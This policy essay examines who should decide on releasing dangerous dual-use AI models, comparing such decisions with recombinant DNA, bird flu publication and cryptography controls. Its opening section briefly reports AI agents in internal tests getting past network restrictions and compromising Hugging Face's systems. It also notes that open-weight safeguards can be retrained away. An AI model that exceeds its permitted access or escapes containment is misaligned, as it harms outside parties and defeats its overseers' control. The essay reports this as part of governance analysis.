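# Who should have a voice in decisions about releasing dangerous AI capabilities

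## What a release decision is and who can take part in it

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws in software and writes working attacks that exploit them. A browser maker can use such a model to repair its code, but a criminal can use it to break into computers that run the browser.

Dangerous AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm, and their misuse could do severe damage. They tend to appear first in frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at their time. A release decision is the choice of whether to make such a model available, when, to whom and under what limits, and whether to withdraw it later. The company that built the model has usually made this decision. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of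 Generative AI Release*, found no standards body for release decisions, and observed that developers probably understand a system best but rarely have all the expertise needed to judge its wider effects. Governments, outside testers and security firms have since gained differing amounts of say in the decision. How much say they and the public should have is disputed.

### The range of release options

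Solaiman placed ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. For dangerous capabilities, five positions on such a scale matter most: internal use only, chosen partners, vetted users, general access with safeguards, and open weights.

A model in internal use runs only for the developer's own staff and systems. Outsiders know least about this stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies have become more open about their public releases, but that the rules for internal releases remain obscure and may be largely absent at some companies. Yet the most advanced models often go into internal use first. A developer can stop internal use quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a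 model trained to work alone for long periods. Limited internal use exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. But an unreleased model can still do harm outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

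In the next wider form of release, the developer chooses organisations and gives them the model for agreed purposes. Developers can also give access to vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access. People apply, the developer checks them, and those who pass get capabilities that the developer withholds from everyone else. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Applicants describe their security work, prove who they are and attest to their own security controls. Independent researchers can apply only for the tier called Defense Access. For the most demanding tier, Specialized Access, the company reviews every organisation together with the US government.

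General access opens the model to anyone with an account and relies on safeguards, measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, had safeguards that blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and switched the user to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the safeguards would also block some legitimate security work.

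With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that safeguards count for less here because a user who has the weights can retrain the model at little cost until the safeguards stop working, and licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor what people do with the model.

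Open weights are therefore the only option that nobody can reverse. In the other four, the developer can normally keep the model on computers it controls, so it can narrow or end access. Researchers call this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes as the power to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. But if partners receive the weights themselves, a leak can turn a restricted release into an open one. Solaiman cites the image model Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, twelve days after its developer first offered hosted access. Users also still know about any flaws they found with the model's help before it was switched off.

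The effect of one developer's caution also depends on what its competitors do. In 2025, as Özcan and colleagues point out, Anthropic flagged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. The *Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. On that estimate, withholding a capability gives defenders a fairly short time to prepare.

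### Five questions inside one decision

People often argue about a release as if it were a single yes or no. It contains at least five questions, which different people can answer:

- What threshold counts as dangerous?
- Who tests the model?
- Who gets early access?
- When does access widen?
- Who can withdraw the model?

The threshold depends on how much risk is acceptable, and industries differ on who decides that. In US aviation, the regulator decides, and a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI companies set their own thresholds and mostly define them by what a model can do, without giving figures for the likelihood or severity of harm. Companies also differ in how they respond when a model reaches the threshold. Under Meta's framework, reaching it is a reason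 not to release the model or to stop development, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI it triggers stricter safeguards.

Testing provides the evidence for judging whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and that none found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. A developer that chooses the testers and sets their time limit also influences what they are likely to find.

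Early access is a public safety measure that also benefits whoever receives it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the comparison group, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and a count of published flaws does not measure how many remain in the code. Still, an effect of that size gives firms reason to contest who receives early access.

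To calculate when access should widen, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats release as a game in which the developer moves first by choosing how long defenders have the model to themselves. For the step from Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best choice was 24 rounds, about 168 days, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The result depends on an assumed penalty for delay and a game with only two vulnerabilities, so it is a poor timetable, but the calculation is useful for making the trade-off explicit. Anthropic actually opened Fable 5, with its safeguards, 63 days after announcing the partner programme. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends a written memorandum, which is less exact but probably more practical. It would list the groups affected, estimate each group's chance of getting the capability with and without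 the release, and define what would reopen the decision.

A government can take part in the decision to withdraw a model, even though the developer runs the computers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling both for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

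### The parties and their interests

Developers see the training data, the test results and the early failures, but they know much less about the hospitals and banks that bear the consequences. Waiting loses them revenue and perhaps their place among competitors, though a harmful release could damage their reputation. The financial pressure to release is strong. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. But Axios noted that selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their strongest models while keeping them from attackers, so a decision to withhold a model is weak evidence that commercial motives played no part.

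A company's staff do not always share its managers' view, and they learn of incidents before outsiders do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests whether models behave as intended, stayed, and estimated the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than ten per cent. Employees may put their careers at risk by objecting, and some may have pay that depends on the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the person who challenges a decision to have nothing to gain from the release.

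Security practitioners are the people who find, fix or defend against software flaws. They include independent researchers, company defenders and the maintainers of open-source software, and they know things that no test of a model can reveal, such as how long a repair takes to reach the machines that need it. Their interests differ. Many independent researchers earn bounties, which are payments for each valid flaw they report. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the code of firms with access to Mythos Preview reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. A firm with access may gain from keeping it limited, while a researcher without access gains from widening it. Some practitioners also depend on support from AI developers and may hesitate to criticise them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity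 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

A developer's home government (the United States, for Anthropic and OpenAI) has intelligence about foreign attackers that companies lack. It is responsible for military networks and has a stake in the safety of power and water supplies. It also wants its own industry to outcompete foreign rivals. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, pursues both national security and "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so it could have its own uses for a model that is good at cyberattacks.

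Foreign governments know their own infrastructure and depend on choices made in another country. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia, and Mosk concludes that restricted release leaves software security uneven between countries. Allies have needed Anthropic's permission to take part. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access when Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations in June 2026. Foreign governments also have their own spies and national industries, so they may seek access for more than defence.

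The remaining group is the general public. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners in the expanded programme, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few of these people could follow a technical argument about exploits, but they know which services they cannot do without and which losses they would not accept. Their interests also differ. A shopkeeper who wants a cheap way to check a website is worse off if a developer withholds a model, but releasing it may harm a patient whose hospital runs unrepaired software. People's conclusions can also depend a good deal on who explains the risk to them.

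### Four degrees of voice

A voice is any role in the decision, and the weakest is being informed. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the partner programme for Mythos Preview, promised a public report within 90 days on what the company had learned. Readers of such a report can object, but they cannot change a choice the company has already made.

People who are consulted give advice before the decision, but the decision-maker can ignore it. The outside testers of Fable 5 had this role. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI lists consultation with internal and external experts among the sources for its risk assessments. Even consultation can be optional, since under the framework the company "may" seek outside input, as noted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's duties to its charitable mission. Rosenbacke and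 colleagues distinguish the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it, and find that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop a system.

A person with a vote helps determine the result but cannot decide it alone. Few people have a vote on releases. The closest example is probably a seat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time directors of the nonprofit that oversees the company. The members jointly make a decision that binds OpenAI, though the company has not published the document that details the committee's authority.

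The committee as a whole has something close to a veto, the power to stop a release whatever the others want. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. The American order of 12 June worked as a veto after release. Developers have a veto by default, because nobody else can release a model they keep to themselves, except through theft or legal compulsion.

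The same party can have a veto on one of the five questions and no say on another. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask whether its model is a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, notes that the developer can do little to contest the decision, because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard. The government and the developer share decisions about early access. The government may have the model for up to 30 days, and it works with the developer to select trusted partners, the organisations that receive the model next. The order gives the government no power over general release. Participation is voluntary, and the text rules out a mandatory licence. The directive against Fable 5, issued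 ten days later, relied on export controls instead.

Trusted partners get the model before almost anyone else, but the order gives them no say in the threshold, the tests, the choice of other partners or the date access widens.

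## Citizens and scientists decide on risky biology, 1974 to 2012

In the 1970s molecular biologists had to settle who should control a risky new technique for making recombinant DNA. Researchers cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces. They can put the result into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and may gain new abilities, such as making a drug or a toxin.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the dispute to an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. Berg's group wanted to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the plan after consulting colleagues. Two years later, researchers at a conference learned how easily a new enzyme could splice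 DNA from different sources, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of the study. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, during most of the argument that followed.

In April 1974 Berg met for a day with six scientists he had picked. In a report released in July, they asked researchers everywhere to observe a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

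### Asilomar

Berg took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice himself. Nearly all the scientists were leading molecular biologists, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. A few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the antiwar movement, had nobody at Asilomar, and the organisers were only part of the reason. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes one of the group's members, Jonathan King, who thought that sending a single left-wing scientist to a conference of 150 people would have been "a set-up". Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that the real discussion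 had come from "pretty old people" while the graduate students kept quiet.

The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda and confined the conference to accidents, the part of the danger that biologists could manage inside their own laboratories. David Baltimore, opening the conference for them, called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare but said that the meeting was not designed to address that. A working group of participants wanted the final declaration to call for an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. The organisers left this out, and Baltimore explained that some participants saw it as a matter of free inquiry. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme that used the technique.

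On the last morning the participants received a statement that the organisers had written overnight. It proposed that researchers match precautions to the estimated hazard and postpone some experiments. The precautions would include physical containment, in laboratories built to keep organisms in, and biological containment, using microbes too weak to survive outside. Berg wanted an informal consensus, but Brenner pressed for a show of hands on whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Just before lunch, Berg called a vote on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against the statement, among them James Watson, who had helped to write the call for the moratorium.

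The next day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The people at the meeting had voted on what became national policy, and the public had learned of it from the newspapers.

Science for the People had argued in an open letter that such decisions needed public participation and that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. Some of the signers were molecular biologists themselves. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The lawyers made a similar point in person, saying that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say. They also described lawsuits, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement among themselves.

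The complaint was fair about the procedure, since the scientists were writing rules that would slow their own work. But their self-interest did not produce lax rules. The Asilomar limits stayed largely in place until the end of 1978, and Fredrickson later wrote that they were strict enough to hinder the experiments that could have measured the risk. Watson eventually dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

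### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

After scientists at Asilomar asked how to do the research safely, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked whether researchers should do it in their city at all. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how this question arose from Harvard's plan to build a laboratory at P3, the second strictest of four levels of physical containment. In February 1976 Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper, but the notice described the project as renovation and didn't mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's internal review. In June a local weekly ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary passed to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

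Vellucci had fought Harvard for years over parking and buildings, and another fight suited him politically. He also represented people in industrial East Cambridge who had long watched others decide where to put hazardous workplaces. At the council's hearings he asked whether the work would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory far from any town. State law gave cities broad powers over threats to public health, so the council could act. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* records that on 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments needing the two highest levels of containment. *A Controversy On Tape*, a later history, gives the length as six months. The council also voted to create a review board.

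The city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who should sit on the board. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) rejected two obvious designs. He expected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to split into camps that tried to win over the neutral members. He decided against a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without settled views. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life", whom he picked himself, whereas the organisers of modern mini-publics draw members by lot.

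Nine people agreed to serve:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a former mayor who was in business, as vice-chair
- a physician certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood committee
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run an urban and environmental policy programme at Tufts University

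None of the board's members was a molecular biologist, and nobody represented Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). But calling the board "lay" needs some qualification, because at least three members worked in health and two had held elected office. At least one member also had prior sympathies, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

The board was asked only to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire scientific consultants if the city manager approved, and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees. It had no power to permit or forbid anything. Its members met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Scheffler writes that they worked as a kind of citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all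 reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard would have ruled out almost any experiment, but the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions.

The conditions required every P3 experiment to use bacteria that the NIH had certified at a biological containment level called EK2. Laboratories would check that their strains were pure and test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics. They would train all staff, try to detect whether the bacteria had survived in workers' intestines, and report any unusual illness to the city. Each institution's safety committee would include technicians and at least one outsider from the community. The board declined to rule on the philosophical questions about genetic engineering, which it considered beyond its remit.

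The board reported on 21 December 1976. Mayor Vellucci still wanted a complete ban, and Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that he joined the other councillors only after his own amendment failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) records a vote of nine to none on 7 February. The ordinance turned the board's conditions into law and banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure of the laboratory. A permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect the sites. The board had only an advisory role, but the council adopted nearly all of its recommendations.

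Contemporaries on both sides thought the board's lay members had done well at judging a technical risk. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quoted praise from George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research. Wald said the board had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". The members had evidently learned enough to write specific rules, and they had resisted a popular mayor who wanted a ban.

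It is harder to say whether the board estimated the danger correctly. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unique dangers. On that view, the board's extra precautions added little safety. They also restricted research. Baltimore, who worked at MIT, complained to its provost that Cambridge forbade work that the NIH allowed. But the experts at Asilomar had also been too cautious in hindsight, and in 1976 nobody had the data to know. The board probably did about as well as the specialists, who could not answer the question either. It was a single panel of hand-picked members with a question limited to local health, so its record is weak evidence of how a randomly selected group would handle a broader one.

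Few had predicted that Cambridge's rules would later help it attract biotechnology companies. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge even though they knew its rules were stricter than most. They wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the argument over regulation there had ended, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville next door, where about 200 residents came to question the plan and the city would not issue a permit. It settled in Cambridge in 1982. Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry by giving investors a stable set of rules. The universities would have attracted companies anyway, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

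### Outsiders join the NIH committee

A city could regulate only the laboratories within its limits. For most of the country the important body was the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had adopted the Asilomar rules. Its first members were mainly biomedical researchers, and the NIH also funded much of the research.

In late 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, expanded the committee to include several people from outside science. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, later became its chair. The National Library of Medicine notes that several scientists protested, including Berg, who feared that lay members would not understand the issues.

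With outside members, the enlarged committee went on overseeing the field without the gridlock some had feared. After some delays, the rules loosened quickly in the early 1980s. The new members did not prevent this change, though they may not have caused it, since evidence that the research was safe had already been accumulating. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers proposed abolishing the committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and Thornton relaxed the rules further but kept the committee, partly to reassure the public.

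Walters, an insider, thought people saw the committee as representative of public opinion because its membership had broadened and because it met in public and published its records. He estimated that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most. The committee was weakest in overseeing industry, because the NIH could threaten a university scientist's grants, but companies without federal money submitted their plans voluntarily.

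### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the dispute had moved from whether scientists should do risky experiments to whether they should publish them. Nobody can take back a published method, just as nobody can take back open weights. NIH (2011) explained that the H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them. Two groups had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent one to *Nature*.

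The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), created after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* reported that the advice was unanimous. The board's chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, told Scientific American that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous" (*Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*). The board had 23 voting members, all academic scientists or public health officials, and 18 government members without a vote.

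Both journals agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. This would have been trusted access to a scientific method, but the government had no system for providing it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then held its own meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. It invited only people with "direct involvement or knowledge", according to a notice reprinted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012). AFP's *Scientists debate bird flu studies at WHO* (2012) reported that 22 people took part in the closed meeting, including both research teams and representatives of both journals. Avian Flu Diary's *WHO Releases List of Participants* (2012) also lists a senior Indonesian health official.

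Participants at the meeting backed full publication. They judged that sharing the details with selected people was impractical and that the findings could help public health, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. They also extended the research pause that flu scientists had begun in January. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, did not support full publication. The authors and editors, who had a direct interest in the result, were among those deciding.

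The American board met again in closed session at the end of March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board heard from the authors, flu experts, journal editors and security specialists, and expected a classified briefing. The members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted twelve to six to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

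The majority thought that the revised papers did not give anyone a near-term way to cause harm. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations might help health workers spot dangerous strains, and members worried that withholding them would damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters thought the altered virus seemed as dangerous as its parent, based on Fouchier's data, and they doubted that the information would soon be useful for existing surveillance.

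After the Geneva meeting, the board was no longer answering the same question, so its new decision does not show that the meeting changed its mind. The researchers had rewritten their papers and clarified their results, and the board's choices had changed too. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had in effect removed the option of releasing the details only to vetted experts, leaving full publication or none. He called the classified briefing incomplete and useless, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Whoever set the agenda therefore had a good deal of influence over the vote, whatever the members thought of the science. Both journals published the papers later that year.

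The board still wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them. Its voting members were all specialists, and the WHO's invitation rule excluded people whose only qualification was a stake in the outcome. Foreign experts could speak to the American board but had no vote, although a pandemic would have crossed borders. The researchers had already made the viruses by the time either body met, and the board advised that review should start early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready.

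## Cryptography moves from secret review to open standards, 1975 to 2000

Thirty years before the bird flu dispute, American cryptographers tried their own system for reviewing papers before publication. Cryptography is the design of codes that keep messages secret or prove who sent them. Until the 1970s, governments did almost all the work in the field, and the NSA dominated it in the United States.

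Open research threatened both the NSA's eavesdropping and its protection of American messages. Wallerstein (1982) set out the agency's concerns in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. A foreign government might adopt a published cipher that the NSA could not break, or realise that its existing one was weak. It might also learn something about American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Some machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing equipment to last until 2030. American law therefore treated encryption as a munition. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that anyone exporting it came under the same rules as a seller of rocket launchers.

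### Distrust over the Data Encryption Standard

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for unclassified government data that banks and other businesses also came to use. IBM had designed the cipher, and the NSA had recommended changes. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. An attacker who knows the method can still try every possible key, and each bit removed from the key halves the number of keys to try. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on declassified documents, writes that the NSA tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made the search 65,536 times easier. IBM and the NSA compromised on 56 bits, which made the search 256 times easier than with 64.

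Two Stanford researchers, Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie, campaigned unsuccessfully for a stronger cipher than DES. Other critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness known only to the designers. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said in 1979 that the charge of tampering was "totally false". Years later he explained that the agency had wanted a cipher that would protect companies from competitors but not from a country with dedicated codebreakers. The compromise was defensible, but the people who relied on DES could not evaluate it while the NSA denied having made it.

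The critics were right that the DES key was too short, but they were probably wrong that the cipher had a trapdoor. For nineteen years nobody found a threatening attack faster than trying all the keys, according to ACM (1994), a society of computing professionals whose panel reviewed the government's policy. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in under three days.

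The NSA had meanwhile clashed with researchers over publication. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. They had used no secret material, yet according to an internal NSA history, the agency regarded the technique as classified. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote from his home address to the engineering society that published Hellman's work, warning that such papers might violate arms export law. Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman to present two graduate students' papers for them at a conference that October. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him.

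George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose how the device worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. It withdrew the order that June, after public protests.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

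Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history. He then sought a voluntary arrangement with the universities. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents them, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the National Science Foundation. The nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. Davida was one of the scientists. Wallerstein's description of the group mentions nobody from the companies that wanted to use encryption.

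The group did not seek security clearances, so it could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed and accepted the need as a working hypothesis. It rejected a compulsory system partly for that reason, and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily if they had a choice.

Under the plan it recommended, authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would consult the technical societies and then choose which topics it wanted to see. It would return each paper promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have to submit their papers or accept the result of a review, so the decision to publish would remain theirs.

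Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be a first step toward a compulsory one. He also expected the NSA to cite the group's report as proof that the government needed to impose controls.

The scheme was fairly mild. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in two and settled both with the authors. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) quotes an NSA spokeswoman who put the approval rate at about 93 per cent. ACM's panel found that the agency had made few requests and that academics did not feel imposed upon. These figures leave out papers that authors never submitted and topics they avoided, but the compulsory system Davida feared did not come about.

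The NSA could also influence research through funding. It reviewed grant applications to the NSF, and in 1980 it offered to pay for part of a project by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA cipher. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his work, and he eventually got money from the NSF. But even expert reviewers could miss important work. The NSA had approved the grant that Ronald Rivest used to develop RSA because his proposal was too general for the agency to see the threat.

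The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through, and it could not stop a paper from spreading once a determined reader had a copy. In 1989 Xerox delayed a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish, but called the delay a business decision. One of Merkle's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites. Inman recalled that the review scheme fell apart after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied, although ACM described it as still running in 1994.

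### The Clipper chip

In 1987 Congress gave NIST responsibility for civilian computer security standards and left the NSA an advisory role. The two agencies soon agreed that a joint working group would review proposed security techniques for national security concerns before NIST disclosed them. Critics thought this gave back to the NSA much of the authority Congress had taken away.

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone attachment that encrypted calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to adopt a chip that the NSA was designing. The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. It used a strong secret cipher named Skipjack, but the government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. A call would work like this:

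1. The two telephones agree on a session key, a secret number for that call only.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own permanent key. It adds its serial number and a checksum, a short number that lets another chip check the package, and encrypts everything with a key common to all the chips.
3. The chip sends this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, to the other telephone. The chip there will not decrypt the call without a valid package.
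4. Investigators with legal authority tap the line and record the call. The FBI opens the package and reads the serial number.
5. NIST and a division of the Treasury each hold half of the chip's permanent key. They release the halves, and the FBI combines them.
6. The permanent key unlocks the session key, which unlocks the conversation.

The police had a reasonable case. *Encryption and Law Enforcement* (Denning, 1994), which gave mainly their perspective, pointed out that encryption can stop illegal access but also interfere with lawful interception. Supporters added that Clipper would give ordinary callers better protection than they had, and that its audit trail would make illegal taps easier to detect. They had less evidence that encryption was already hurting investigations. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, reported 91 recent surveillance orders that agencies could not fully carry out,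 but 59 involved cellular phones or special calling features such as call forwarding.

In July 1993 the government asked for comments on making Clipper's system a voluntary federal standard. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports replies from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were hostile. Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption, and 193 objected to the secret cipher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of these comments by email, so the comments are a poor measure of public opinion. But seven federal bodies complained that the government had not announced the details of the system.

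NIST answered the objections one by one but kept the plan. It stressed that use was voluntary and argued that Skipjack had to stay secret because manufacturers could otherwise build the cipher without the escrow feature. It did make technical changes in response to comments, such as adding an explicit rule that two agents would each generate and store half of a chip's key. The Commerce Department approved the standard in February 1994. The public was able to comment only after the president had announced the policy.

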